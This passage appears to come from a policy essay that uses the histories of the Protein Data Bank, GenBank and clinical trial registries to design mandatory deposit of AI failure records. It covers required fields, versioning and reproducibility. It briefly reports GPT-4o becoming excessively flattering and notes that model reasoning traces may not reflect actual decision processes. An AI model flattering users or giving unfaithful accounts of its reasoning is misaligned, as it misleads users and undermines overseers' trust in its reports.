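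*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to biologists studying a nematode worm, who shared unfinished data to catch errors and coordinate their work. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, brought the habit to the Human Genome Project. The project's leaders also feared that patents on genes would obstruct research. Several scientists and administrators objected that releasing data prematurely could harm its quality and disrupt normal publishing.

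Money helped settle the argument, because NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing. To stay in the project, Germany, Japan and France needed exceptions to existing or planned policies that conflicted with daily release. The project's leaders also had to protect the people who produced the data, who still hoped to publish their own analyses. Between 1998 and 2003, the leaders repeatedly revised the terms on which outsiders could use the sequences.

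### Trial registries

Trial registration started in 1997, when the US Congress passed a law ordering a public registry of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases, mainly so that patients could find experimental treatments. That registry became ClinicalTrials.gov. The law left out most other trials, did not require sponsors to report results and set no specific penalty for those who ignored it.

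Medical journals then made registration compulsory in practice, which the law had not done. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if its investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The editors wanted to stop sponsors from publishing the trials that went well and withholding the others. In June 2004, New York's attorney general had sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that the company had concealed unfavourable trials of an antidepressant in children.

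The rule covered trials that started enrolling after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had to be registered by 13 September. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) found that the number of registered trials rose 73% in those months, from 13,153 to 22,714. Much of this increase was probably a backlog of older trials being registered to meet the September deadline.

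The editors' rule was hard to evade because a sponsor had to register a trial years before it would want to publish, and before it knew whether the trial would succeed. If it skipped registration and the drug turned out to work, it could not go back and comply.

In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring sponsors to post trial results, which the editors had not required. It covered most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest phase, and results were generally due within a year of collecting the main data. The law allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day and required federal funders to withhold remaining grant money from offenders. A regulation that took effect in January 2017 extended the duty to products that regulators had not yet approved, although sponsors can usually postpone those results. NIH's own policy, which took effect the same day, covers all the trials it funds, including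 early and behavioural trials outside the law. Many sponsors have still missed their deadlines.

### What each gatekeeper could reach

| | Protein structures | Gene sequences | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gatekeeper | Journals | Journals | US government |
| Later gatekeepers | Funders, then the bank itself | Funders of the Human Genome Project | Journals, then a stronger law and NIH |
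| What depositors got | Publication, and at first a year's head start | Publication, without having to print the sequence | Access to leading journals, and a way to find patients |
| First rule | Holds of one and four years | Submission before publication | Serious diseases only, no results |
| Later rule | Release on publication, experimental data compulsory | Daily release within the genome project | Results within a year, with fines |

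Journal requirements worked fastest, probably because researchers need to publish and a few editors can change the rules for a whole field. However, a journal cannot compel deposit from someone who does not want to publish. This was a minor problem in structural biology, where people who solve a structure usually want the credit. In medicine, unpublished trials were the main problem, and it took a law to get their results reported. AI failures look more like unpublished trials, because a company whose product has harmed a customer seldom wants to write a paper about it.

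A funder can set a deposit deadline that doesn't depend on a paper, as NIGMS and the genome project did, but only for the people it pays. The crystallographers had a further advantage over anyone seeking mandatory deposit of AI failures, because many of those who demanded the rule would have to follow it and would benefit from access to one another's structures. AI companies could also learn from one another's failures, but they have not petitioned for a deposit rule.

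The case for starting with a lenient rule is fairly good. Letting depositors delay the release of their data kept reluctant crystallographers and companies in the system until depositing was an established practice, and the later rules were stricter. But all three of these databases succeeded, and a field whose rule stayed lenient is less likely to have been studied. The slow tightening also hindered other scientists, who could wait a year for coordinates until 1998. Depositing experimental data did not become compulsory until 2008.

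The rules also did not tighten automatically. Faster laboratory methods undermined the argument for letting crystallographers hold back their data, and Congress took ten years to require trial results. An AI rule that began with long holds could set dates for shortening them, so that nobody would have to win the argument again.

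## What a record must contain

If deposit is mandatory, someone must decide which facts each record has to include. A record with too few facts is of little use to anyone but its author, but depositors faced with a very long form may skip fields or fill them in carelessly. The sequence archives have unusually direct evidence on the effect of requiring a field, because they counted how many depositors gave the place and date of a sample before and after those fields became compulsory.

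### A dictionary for protein structures

The Protein Data Bank's first file format came from the punched card. Each line had 80 characters, and each fact had a fixed position in it. An atom's serial number had five columns, so a file could hold at most 99,999 atoms. The label for a protein chain had one column, which limited a file to 62 chains (26 uppercase letters, 26 lowercase letters and ten digits). The bank therefore had to split very large structures, such as ribosomes, across several files.

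A working group of the International Union of Crystallography began developing a replacement format, mmCIF, in 1990, and the union approved the first version in 1997. mmCIF identifies each value by name instead of by a fixed position. The item `_refine.ls_d_res_high`, for example, holds the resolution of the data behind a crystal structure. A separate dictionary gives each item's meaning, its units, the type and range of values it can take, and whether an entry must include it. Software can therefore catch a missing or negative resolution before a curator opens the file.

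The dictionary had more than 4,400 items by 2017 (Burley, Berman and colleagues, 2017, *RCSB Protein Data Bank*). About 250 apply only to NMR and about 1,200 only to electron microscopy, so no depositor needs all of them.

Crystallographers were slow to adopt mmCIF. The old format worked for the small and medium-sized structures that most of them studied, and they could read and edit it in any text editor. Their programs also depended on it, so a laboratory that switched would have had to replace working software. Much of the benefit would have gone instead to the database and to people who analyse thousands of structures at once.

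wwPDB made progress by going to the programmers. In 2011 the developers of the main crystallography programs agreed to support mmCIF. It became the bank's master format in 2014, and from 1 July 2019 wwPDB required it for new crystal structures. By then the main programs could write mmCIF files themselves, so most depositors had little extra work to do.

The switch took 22 years after the dictionary was approved, which is too slow for AI, but the order of events seems worth copying. An AI developer's logging software could write the required fields while the system runs. An engineer who has to reconstruct them weeks after a failure will probably leave many of them blank.

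An AI dictionary would have to start small and grow, rather than begin with thousands of items. AI researchers still disagree about how to classify the causes of a failure, whereas crystallographers had decades of shared practice to draw on when they wrote their definitions. *The European Nucleotide Archive in 2024* (O'Cathail, Ahamed and colleagues, 2024) reports that even this long-established archive added 368 terms to its sample checklists in one update, for a total of 1,031.

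### Where and when

For years, GenBank and its partners mostly let depositors choose whether to state where and when they had collected an organism. Someone who sequences a fish to study one gene may not need this information, but a conservation biologist who later wants to find out whether the species has lost genetic diversity can't use the sequence without it.

Scholz, Freitag and colleagues (2022) reported in *Multilateral benefit-sharing from digital sequence information* that only 16% of the sequences in the INSDC had a country of origin. They judged that 44% of the rest could and should have had one. Others, such as sequences from a strain that laboratories have bred for decades, have no useful country to record. If depositors had given the country wherever they should have, the share would have been about 53%.

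*Poor data stewardship will hinder global genetic diversity surveillance* (Toczydlowski, Liggins and colleagues, 2021) examined one part of the collection, the raw genomic data from wild and domesticated plants, animals and other complex organisms. It found that 14% of the 327,577 organisms recorded there had both coordinates and a year of collection.

They then tried to recover the missing facts from the papers. Of 848 datasets that looked useful for conservation, they found papers for 739 and confirmed that 493 covered the genetic diversity of wild populations. After about 2,000 hours, they had both coordinates and a year for only 33% of the 493, or 39% if a place name counted as a location. The only remaining option was to ask the scientists to search their files and memories, which gets less likely to work every year.

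Some of those scientists had never recorded the place and date, because their own study did not need them. In most cases, though, Toczydlowski and colleagues inferred from the study's purpose that somebody had known both. The depositors had either left them out or typed them into the wrong field.

The details of an AI failure are likely to be harder to recover than those of a biological sample. A biologist may still have a field notebook ten years later, but a company may delete conversation logs after a month.

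### The 2023 rule

In November 2021 the INSDC announced that it would require the place and time of collection, and it introduced the rule for new samples in 2023. A depositor must now give at least the country and year, or choose a reason for leaving them out.

In the four months before the change, 70% of the samples submitted to the European archive had a country and 52% had a collection date. In the four months after it, 92% had a country and 91% had a collection date (Yuan, Ahamed and colleagues, 2023, *The European Nucleotide Archive in 2023*). The remaining samples had a declared reason for the missing information.

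*DDBJ update in 2025* (Ara, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares samples submitted to the Japanese archive in the full years before and after 17 May 2023. The share with a country recorded rose from 71.2% of 120,425 samples to 90.9% of 166,372. The number without one fell from about 35,000 to about 15,000, even though the archive received many more samples.

Neither comparison has a control group, and the mix of samples changed. Antarctica, for example, accounted for 6.4% of the Japanese archive's samples in the second year but was not among the leading places in the first. Ara and colleagues acknowledge that the shares vary from year to year. But the two archives started and ended with almost the same shares as each other, despite having different depositors and covering different periods, so the rule is by far the most likely explanation.

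Biologists could not have transformed their fieldwork in the four months the change took, so many of them must already have had the dates and not bothered to enter them. A required field works well in that situation, but less well when the depositor never had the information.

### Reasons for a missing value

Without a list of permitted reasons for omitting a value, the rule would have forced some depositors either to invent one or not to deposit. The INSDC's list includes "lab stock", for cultured cells and for model organisms under long-term laboratory control, and "endangered species", for animals or plants that a precise location could put at risk. It also covers synthetic DNA, data agreements that predate the rule, and human samples whose details could identify someone.

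A stated reason for omitting a location is much more useful than a blank. A researcher who sees "endangered species" knows that the location probably exists and that asking the depositor might be worthwhile, while "lab stock" means there is no location to find. Counting the reasons can also show whether depositors use one suspiciously often.

Depositors can sometimes give a less precise value rather than no value. For some mpox virus genomes, the Japanese archive published a range of dates instead of the exact day, to protect the patients' privacy.

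These counts show how often depositors filled in the field, but not how often they filled it in correctly. A hurried depositor could enter the laboratory's country instead of the country where a colleague caught the fish, and the entry would still count. If the rule led people to guess, some of the increase from 70% to 92% would be wrong entries.

The European archive can catch some mistakes by comparing fields. It labels samples as marine, freshwater or terrestrial once from the species and once from the coordinates, as O'Cathail and colleagues describe. If a marine species has coordinates in the middle of a continent, one of the two is probably wrong. A database of AI failures could make similar checks, such as whether the developer offered the stated model version on the date of the failure.

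### Vague outcomes in trial registries

Trial registries have received entries that are accurate but too vague to be useful. The World Health Organization publishes a minimum data set that every registered trial should provide. It has grown from 20 items to 24 and includes the sponsor, the source of funding, the condition, the treatment, the planned number of participants, and the primary outcome (the main result the trial will measure). The medical journal editors who made registration compulsory in practice also require these items, and they consider a registration inadequate if its entries are uninformative.

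The primary outcome needs the most care. The WHO asks for the outcome's name, the method of measurement and the time of measurement, so "depression" alone is not enough. A good entry might be "depression, measured by the Beck score, 18 weeks after treatment ends".

In 2011 Deborah Zarin, who then ran ClinicalTrials.gov, and colleagues distinguished four levels of detail in an outcome:

1. The general area, such as anxiety.
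2. The measuring instrument, such as a particular questionnaire.
3. The quantity, such as the change in a patient's score since the start.
4. The way of combining patients, such as the average change or the share who improved by half.

A sponsor that stops at the first level can choose later which result to report. If it registers only "anxiety", then uses three questionnaires at four different times and analyses each set of scores in two ways, it has 24 results and can publish the best one without contradicting its registration. Counting completed fields would not reveal this problem.

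A company could meet a requirement to describe an AI failure with a vague entry. If the form had a single free-text box, "The assistant gave an inappropriate answer" would be enough. Separate boxes for the user's request, what the system did and what it should have done would make vagueness harder, although a determined company could still be vague in all three.

### Four templates for AI failures

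Several organisations have drawn up lists of fields for AI incident reports. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lists nine components. They cover the type of event, the harm and its severity, the technical details, the circumstances, the people and organisations involved, and the response. Dixon and Frase based the list on 12 databases and documents about AI and on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity.

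They include near misses in mandatory reporting because a near miss may reveal what prevented the harm. They exclude hazards, meaning unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event, partly because too many such reports could overwhelm the system.

Dixon and Frase ask for a system card, a model card and a datasheet as technical details. These documents describe a system, a model and its training data in general terms. They help an investigator learn what the product was meant to do, but they don't record what it did when it failed. That may be one reason Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

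The OECD's framework is the most influential of the lists. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 they considered essential for other reasons.

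Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: the title, the description, the system's relation to the incident, the submitter, the supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country and the system's name and version are optional.

ETSI, a European standards body, turned this framework into a machine-readable format in March 2026. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) has 30 fields, of which eight are required. Seven match the OECD's mandatory criteria, and the eighth is the version number of the ETSI format. A record can therefore be valid without identifying the version of the AI.

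The published schema, which defines the format for software, needs more testing. It lacks several commas, so a program could not load it as printed. The severity list contains "incident" twice and omits "disaster", the OECD's highest level. These errors are easy to fix, and regular use, which the protein dictionary has had for decades, would have exposed them quickly.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a decentralised network in which companies, governments and independent collectors can each publish records on their own servers. This avoids an argument about who should run the database, but it leaves no central staff to return incomplete records to their authors, as staff at the Protein Data Bank and GenBank can.

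An international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, is being developed from the OECD framework at the OECD's request. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* (Garris) describes a working draft with 36 data elements in five categories, the largest of which covers the harm. The draft includes near misses and has a target date of October 2027. It does not specify who must report, to whom or in what circumstances, so a government would still have to write those rules.

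Ezell and colleagues asked what an investigator would need to find the cause of an AI agent's failure. They sort the possible causes into three groups. The first is the system itself, including its training and its scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. The second is the context, such as an ambiguous request or a malicious web page. The third is what they call cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, makes a poor choice, or carries out a good choice badly.

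One example is a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. It might duplicate existing code because it missed the original, or it might build its own form for card numbers when a safer, ready-made one was available. The first is a problem of observation and the second of judgement, so they probably need different fixes. To tell which occurred, an investigator would need to see what information the assistant had.

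Ezell and colleagues propose that the report contain a redacted log, the exact version of the model and system, the settings, and a description of the tools. The developer would keep the complete logs and internal documents and show them to investigators on request.

The table compares the four finished templates. "Required" means a full report should contain the field, and "kept" means the developer stores the information for investigators.

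| Field | Dixon and Frase (CSET) | Perset and colleagues (OECD) | ETSI | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of harm and severity | Required | Required | Required | Absent |
| Date | Required | Optional | Optional | Kept |
| Country or location | Required | Optional | Optional | Kept |
| Exact system version | Absent, but a model card may give it | Optional | Optional | Required |
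| Safeguards in place | Required | Absent | Absent | Kept |
| Prompts, outputs and other logs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required if not sensitive, otherwise kept |
| Tools available to the system | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required |
| Steps or settings to reproduce the failure | Absent | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Number of uses or tests | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Reason for a missing value | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

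### What the templates leave out

The sequence archives started to require a date and country in 2023, but the OECD made both optional in 2025, and so did ETSI in 2026. At the European archive, the requirement raised the share of samples with a country by 22 percentage points and the share with a date by 39. If AI developers fill in optional fields about as often as biologists did, perhaps a fifth to two-fifths of records will lack a country or date that the depositor could have supplied.

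The OECD made this choice so that anyone could report an incident, including a bystander who may not know which version of a chatbot a company was using. Perset and colleagues also allow other reporting systems to make more of the criteria mandatory. But the INSDC solved a similar problem with the list of reasons. With such a list, which none of the four templates has, a bystander could choose "not known to submitter", while a developer would have to give the version.

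The lack of a denominator (the number of uses or tests) is just as serious. The OECD and ETSI forms have an optional field for breadth of deployment, but its categories range from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries, so two chatbots could both be in the top category even if one has a hundred times as many users. Dixon and Frase ask for the size of the exposed population, but they define it as the people who suffered harm, so it doesn't provide a denominator either.

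The first three templates also suit incidents better than failures found in testing. All three require the type of harm, so a tester who catches an error before release would have to enter a harm that never happened, and could easily exaggerate or understate it. None has a separate field for the full log, which is the tester's best evidence. The tester could submit the log as the supporting material that the OECD and ETSI require, but could also submit a link to a news article instead.

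Ezell and colleagues' list would support a much better investigation, but it has limits. A model's reasoning trace does not always match the process that produced its action. Logs can also miss earlier events. For example, a browser agent's log may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a website's data policy in a previous session.

Sometimes even the developer cannot find the cause of a failure from the model's behaviour alone. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company later suggested that several training changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. An outside investigator with perfect records of the conversations would still have needed a list of those changes.

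Nobody seems to have tried to complete Ezell and colleagues' list for a large number of failures, so it is also unclear how often companies could do so. Public sources would not be a substitute, since the Agent Incident Registry has no information on tool access for any of its 487 records. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI developer stores none of their data by default, so there may be no log to deposit.

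### Protecting users without emptying the record

Much of the useful information is sensitive. A prompt may contain a patient's history, and the text of a successful attack could help the next attacker. Ezell and colleagues separate what goes in the report from what stays in the developer's own files. This solves much of the problem, because outsiders can learn the version, settings and tools without reading anyone's conversation.

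The sequence archives' exemptions suggest how to handle evidence missing from a public record. A depositor could mark a prompt as "withheld: personal data" or "withheld: weakness not yet fixed", as a biologist can withhold the location of an endangered orchid. "Not retained" would cover prompts from customers whose agreements prevent storage. These labels would tell readers whether the evidence existed and whether an investigator could ask for it.

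Companies would be more tempted than biologists to misuse these reasons. About 9% of the Japanese archive's samples still have no country listed, but a biologist seldom gains much by hiding it. An AI company that fears a lawsuit might mark every prompt as personal data. The database's operators could discourage this by publishing how often each company uses each reason and by checking a sample of the withheld material. They could also set an expiry date for "weakness not yet fixed", after which the company would have to release the prompt or explain why the weakness remained.

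## Identifiers, versions and corrections

A correction, or the release of a prompt that a company had withheld, changes a record that other people may already have cited. Some readers then want the best current account of the case, while others need the version an older paper cited. The Protein Data Bank, GenBank and trial registries serve both groups by keeping the identifier fixed and numbering or dating the changes.

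### How a record changes

GenBank has added a version number to each accession number since February 1999. When the sequence changes, the accession number stays the same and the number after the dot goes up by one. *Genome assemblies and annotations are not static* (Dimonaco, Clare and Vickers, 2026) gives the example of NC_000001.10, the record for human chromosome 1 in RefSeq, which became NC_000001.11. RefSeq uses the same system as GenBank. A paper that cites the full string identifies one exact sequence.

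The version number changes only when the sequence does, so a depositor can correct a species name or a gene's function without changing it. In *Differences in GenBank and RefSeq annotations may affect genomics data interpretation* (2025), Dimonaco and colleagues traced the records of one soil bacterium. Its RefSeq record had changed 65 times since 2002 but had only reached version 4. The GenBank record of the same genome had one major change, in 2016. Researchers cite both, so two papers on this bacterium may rely on different descriptions of its genes. Dimonaco and colleagues also complain that the version numbers don't show why or how a sequence changed.

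GenBank can withdraw a bad record without breaking citations to it. Staff can "suppress" the record, which removes it from searches but lets anyone who has the accession number retrieve it. They can also mark a record "UNVERIFIED", which keeps it in text searches but excludes it from BLAST, the tool that compares new sequences with old ones.

Depositors who wanted to correct the coordinates in a Protein Data Bank entry used to have to replace the whole entry with a new one under a new code. The bank kept the old file and pointed readers to its successor, but papers and other databases still cited the old code. In October 2017 the bank introduced versions under a single code, according to PDBj's *PDB Entry Versioning*. A change to the coordinates, the sequence or the chemical description makes a new major version, and any other change makes a minor one. An entry might go from 1-0 to 1-1 when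 someone corrects its metadata, and then to 2-0 when the depositor corrects the coordinates. The bank keeps every major version, but only the latest minor version of each, according to RCSB PDB's announcement of the system.

ClinicalTrials.gov gives each trial one permanent number and saves a dated copy of the record whenever the sponsor updates it. Anyone can compare two copies side by side. Most updates are routine, such as a new hospital or a later completion date, but readers can also see when a sponsor has changed a trial's main outcome after the trial began.

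Among the AI collections, the Agent Incident Registry most resembles these systems. Kumar and colleagues never reassign a record's number, and they publish which candidate reports they merged into each record, so an outsider can undo a merge that looks wrong.

### Searching whole databases for errors

Versions help only if somebody notices the errors. Because GenBank is open, outsiders have been able to check millions of its records at once.

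One common error is contamination. DNA from reagents, equipment or laboratory staff gets into a sample, and the depositor unknowingly submits it as part of the organism. Steinegger and Salzberg (2020), in *Terminating contamination*, searched for it by comparing GenBank with itself. Their program looked for stretches of at least 100 letters that were at least 90% identical to DNA from another kingdom, such as bacterial DNA in an animal genome. It flagged a match only if the suspect fragment was shorter than 20,000 letters and the sequence it matched was longer. The search took 12 days on one computer and found 2,161,746 contaminated sequences in GenBank and 114,035 in RefSeq. (The paper's abstract swaps the two figures.)

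Steinegger and Salzberg checked for false alarms in the results for 928 high-quality microbial genomes and seven well-studied organisms, including humans. The program had flagged none of them. When they also considered longer fragments, they found apparent bacterial DNA in the reference genomes of humans and a nematode worm. Raw sequencing data supported the worm finding. On average, about 100 short reads covered each position on the worm's chromosome, but only six matched anywhere in the suspect stretch of roughly 4,000 letters.

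*Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* (2024) reports a newer scan of about 1.6 million genome assemblies. This scan flagged a larger share of sequences than the earlier one, but it used a different method, so the increase doesn't show that GenBank got worse. Within the newer scan, the contaminated share of the DNA held steady as the archive grew.

A sequence without errors can still have the wrong species name. Leray, Knowlton and colleagues (2019), in *GenBank is a reliable resource for 21st century biodiversity research*, grouped 4.7 million animal sequences from mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, into clusters that were at least 97% identical. The genes they chose change quickly, so a cluster should normally contain a single species. If a cluster contained sequences labelled as a beetle and a fish, one of the labels was probably wrong.

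They found very few errors at the level of class or order, and somewhat more at the level of genus. They gave the error rate as a range because they could not always tell which label in a cluster was wrong. The upper end applies if the rarest label is right, but the most common label was right in 95% of the clusters they examined, so the true rate is probably nearer the lower end. They did not test species names, which are harder to get right.

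In the largest clusters with conflicting families or genera, 55% of the wrong labels had been correct when the depositor entered them, but biologists had since reclassified the animals. Better checks at deposit would not have prevented these errors.

Fungi are much harder to identify than most animals. *A global meta-analysis of ITS rDNA sequences* (2020) examined 482 GenBank entries labeled *Ganoderma lucidum*, a medicinal mushroom, and reassigned 375 to other species.

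The worst results concern what a protein does. Laboratories have tested only a tiny fraction of known proteins, so most depositors use software that finds a similar protein and copies its label. Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked these labels for 37 families of enzymes whose chemistry was already well understood. They collected 7,255 sequences from four databases and put each through four tests:

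1. Does it resemble the broad group (superfamily) to which the family belongs?
2. Does it resemble the family itself?
3. Does it have the amino acids that the reaction requires?
4. Does it match the family closely enough to pass a threshold set for that family?

Schnoes and colleagues counted a sequence as wrong if it failed any test. In GenBank's protein collection, 85% of the errors were labels more specific than the evidence supported, as when a sequence clearly belonged to the superfamily but not to the named family. The method seems sound, since it correctly classified 26 of 27 proteins that laboratories tested later. But they chose superfamilies in which similar enzymes catalyse different reactions, so their error rates probably overstate the problem for proteins in general.

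| Scan | What it checked | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steinegger and Salzberg | DNA from another kingdom, all of GenBank | 0.54% of entries |
| FCS-GX | Contamination in GenBank genome assemblies | 1.30% of sequences, 0.16% of letters |
| Leray and colleagues | Animal labels, order level | 0.04–0.05% |
| Leray and colleagues | Animal labels, genus level | 0.73–3.47% |
| *Ganoderma* study | Entries under one fungal species name | 78% |
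| Schnoes and colleagues | Enzyme functions, three largely automated databases | 3–63%, depending on superfamily and database |
| Schnoes and colleagues | Enzyme functions, hand-curated Swiss-Prot | Close to 0% for most families |

Error rates rise as a label requires more interpretation, and AI failure records may well follow the same pattern. A company can copy the prompt and output from a log with few mistakes, but identifying the cause of the failure takes judgement, so a field for the cause would probably contain far more errors.

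### How errors spread

A wrong label does more damage when later depositors copy it. Schnoes and colleagues found a bacterial protein labeled "mandelate racemase" that almost certainly does a different job. Eleven very similar sequences had the same label. When they mapped the sequences by date, they often found a single early error followed by a growing cluster of similar proteins with the same mistake. Almost none of the sequences submitted in 1993 were mislabeled, compared with about 40% of those from 2005.

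Contamination can spread in a similar way. Steinegger and Salzberg found 185 nearly identical protein sequences attributed to bacteria from several distant branches of the tree of life. The proteins don't exist. Annotation software had produced the sequences by translating fragments of sheep DNA. A biologist who didn't know this might conclude that evolution had preserved an important protein for a very long time.

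The same thing happens with names. *Taxonomic evaluation of Xylodon (Hymenochaetales, Basidiomycota) in Korea* (2021) attributes a build-up of wrong names for one group of fungi to depositors who identified their specimens by searching GenBank.

Corrections do not spread as easily as errors. Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the wrong labels in GenBank's protein collection, and 96% had not changed. Even if a depositor fixes the original record, the copies stay wrong, because they seldom include the source of their labels. Schnoes and colleagues recommend adding a short code to each label that gives its basis, such as a laboratory experiment or a similarity search.

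AI collections could have the same problem, since several already use language models to classify incidents. If a model labels a new case by comparing it with old ones, an early mistake about the cause could become the standard explanation. A code showing whether each label came from the log or was inferred from similar cases would at least let researchers exclude the inferred ones.

### Who may correct a record

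For most of its history, GenBank has left corrections to depositors. NCBI encourages them to update their records but admits that they seldom do.

In March 2008, *Preserving Accuracy in GenBank*, a letter to *Science* by Bidartondo on behalf of 256 scientists, argued that up to 20% of fungal records might name the wrong organism and that the records' authors would eventually leave the field. It proposed that GenBank adopt the method museums use for plant and animal specimens. Curators never remove the original label. Later experts add their opinions beside it, and the museum files the specimen under the newer name.

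GenBank already let outsiders submit "third-party annotation", but this created a separate record, and the original had no flag or link to warn readers about the problem. Outsiders also needed experimental support and a peer-reviewed paper, even to correct a label. In 2007 there was about one third-party record for every 12,000 records in GenBank.

The proposal met "stiff resistance", according to a headline in *Science*. Even some supporters of community editing had doubts. *Letter to Science about wikifying genome information*, from EcoliWiki, a wiki on the bacterium *E. coli*, warned that opening GenBank itself to editing could be disruptive and suggested that GenBank link to outside wikis instead.

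The fungal records remained a problem. In 2011 *Revealing Natural Relationships among Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Fungi* predicted that a separate annotation website would soon solve it. In 2023 *IMA genome-F18* reported that depositors had submitted more than 100 genomes of *Penicillium* moulds without the correct species name.

GenBank relaxed its position on bacteria, where it had an objective test. Each named bacterial species has one strain designated as its official example, called the type strain. By 2015 GenBank had 4,300 genomes from type strains, so its staff could measure how closely a new genome matched the species on its label. *Meeting report* (Federhen, Rossello-Mora and colleagues, 2016) describes a genome submitted as *Dickeya dadantii* that was 99.99% identical to the type genome of another species and only 82% identical to that of *D. dadantii*. GenBank's staff tried repeatedly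 to reach the submitter but failed.

A workshop of bacterial taxonomists agreed in May 2015 that in clear cases GenBank should itself change the organism's name, add a comment with the evidence and email the submitter. Staff had already tried this on several dozen genomes, giving each submitter two weeks to object. Most never replied, and those who did were happy with the change.

An AI failure database could let a company's account stand as written and attach signed comments from outsiders to the same record. Its staff could overrule the company on facts they can check, such as the date or the model version. Comments would be especially valuable when a company has closed or stopped answering. The database would also need a way to settle disputes.

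### Recalculating old structures

The Protein Data Bank also lets only the original depositor replace an entry's coordinates. But outsiders can do more with its records because the records include the experimental data. A protein structure is an interpretation of those data, and better software can often produce a better interpretation, a process crystallographers call re-refinement.

A project called PDB_REDO automatically recalculates models across the bank from the deposited data, fixes some errors and publishes the results separately. Terwilliger and Bricogne (2014), in *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB*, note that this often improves both the models' fit to the data and their geometry. They estimated that repeating the experiments behind the bank's nearly 90,000 crystal structures would cost $1–10 billion, so recalculating the models is much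 cheaper.

Few of these improvements got into the bank. An outsider could deposit a corrected structure as a new entry linked to the old one, but only with an accompanying peer-reviewed paper. Journals and scientists had little interest in papers that only made corrections, and the original depositor could take one as an insult. Terwilliger and Bricogne also describe "PDB error fatigue", in which crystallographers find so many small errors that they stop fixing them. They proposed that the bank keep the original and the later interpretations together.

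Deposited data also helped expose suspected fraud. In 2007 four crystallographers wrote to *Nature* about a published structure of C3b, an immune protein. The data lacked the signal that water between the molecules in a crystal normally produces, and the model left layers of the crystal with nothing to hold them together. In December 2009 the University of Alabama at Birmingham announced that its investigators had concluded that about a dozen structures from one former researcher, including this one, were probably fabricated. The US Office of Research Integrity found misconduct in 2018.

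Suspicions of this kind, together with the 2008 rule on experimental data, led wwPDB to set up a validation task force. Berman and colleagues report that the task force tried out possible checks on about 70,000 entries to find out what was normal and what was an outlier. The results shaped the validation report that depositors now receive.

An outlier calls for a closer look, but it may not be an error. *Validation of Structures in the Protein Data Bank* (Gore, Sanz García and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an amino acid in the protein annexin. The software always flags its position as abnormal, but the position is real and helps the protein bind calcium.

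*How Trustworthy Are the Genomic Sequences of SARS-CoV-2 in GenBank?* (2024) found at least nine coronavirus genomes in GenBank that were identical to the reference genome from December 2019, though their samples were supposedly collected between 2021 and 2024. These records are unlikely to be authentic, because the virus had been mutating since 2019.

The log of an AI failure is the nearest equivalent to the experimental data. A researcher with the log could reconsider the cause years later with better tools, and might notice if the company had invented or altered the evidence.

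### What a version means for AI

Each record needs one version number for itself, which changes when the record is corrected, and another for the AI system that failed, because an AI system, unlike a protein in the Protein Data Bank, can change while its record stays the same.

Identifying the exact model is easy when its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, because anyone can keep a copy and a short digital fingerprint of the file identifies it exactly. Hosted models are harder to identify because the user sees only a name. For example, OpenAI began to withdraw the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days, so a researcher who read about the problem a week later and opened GPT-4o would have tested a different model.

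A failure record may need more than the exact model version. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the worse answers that some Claude users received in August and September 2025 to three faults in the systems that ran the model. At the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. Two users could have sent the same prompt to the same model at the same moment and received answers of different quality. A record would therefore need the time of the request and an identifier for the server's configuration, which only the company could supply.

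Companies also retire models. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after complaints. That November Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. This promise prevents permanent loss but doesn't give outsiders access. A deposit rule could require the company to rerun a recorded failure on the stored model when an investigator asks, but the company would also need to keep the old software and tools around the model.

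A failure may not recur even on an unchanged system. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random. Developers can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely next token (a word or part of one). In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent an open model the same question 1,000 times at this setting and still got 80 different answers.

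The cause was the way servers group requests from different users. The size of the group affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding and occasionally changes which word the model chooses. When He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. Whoever runs the server can therefore make an answer exactly repeatable, but a customer can't. An agent's run is even harder to repeat, because the websites and files it used may have changed.

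One rerun without a failure is poor evidence that a report was false or that a company has fixed the problem. If a model fails on a prompt once in every 100 runs on average, the chance of seeing no failure in 100 independent runs is 0.99^100, or about 37%. It takes about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

Depositors should record how many times they reran a case and how many of those runs failed. "Failed in 3 of 200 runs" is much more informative than "reproducible" or "not reproducible". If the company later claims a fix, it could add a new version of the record with a second count from the changed system, and leave the first version in place.

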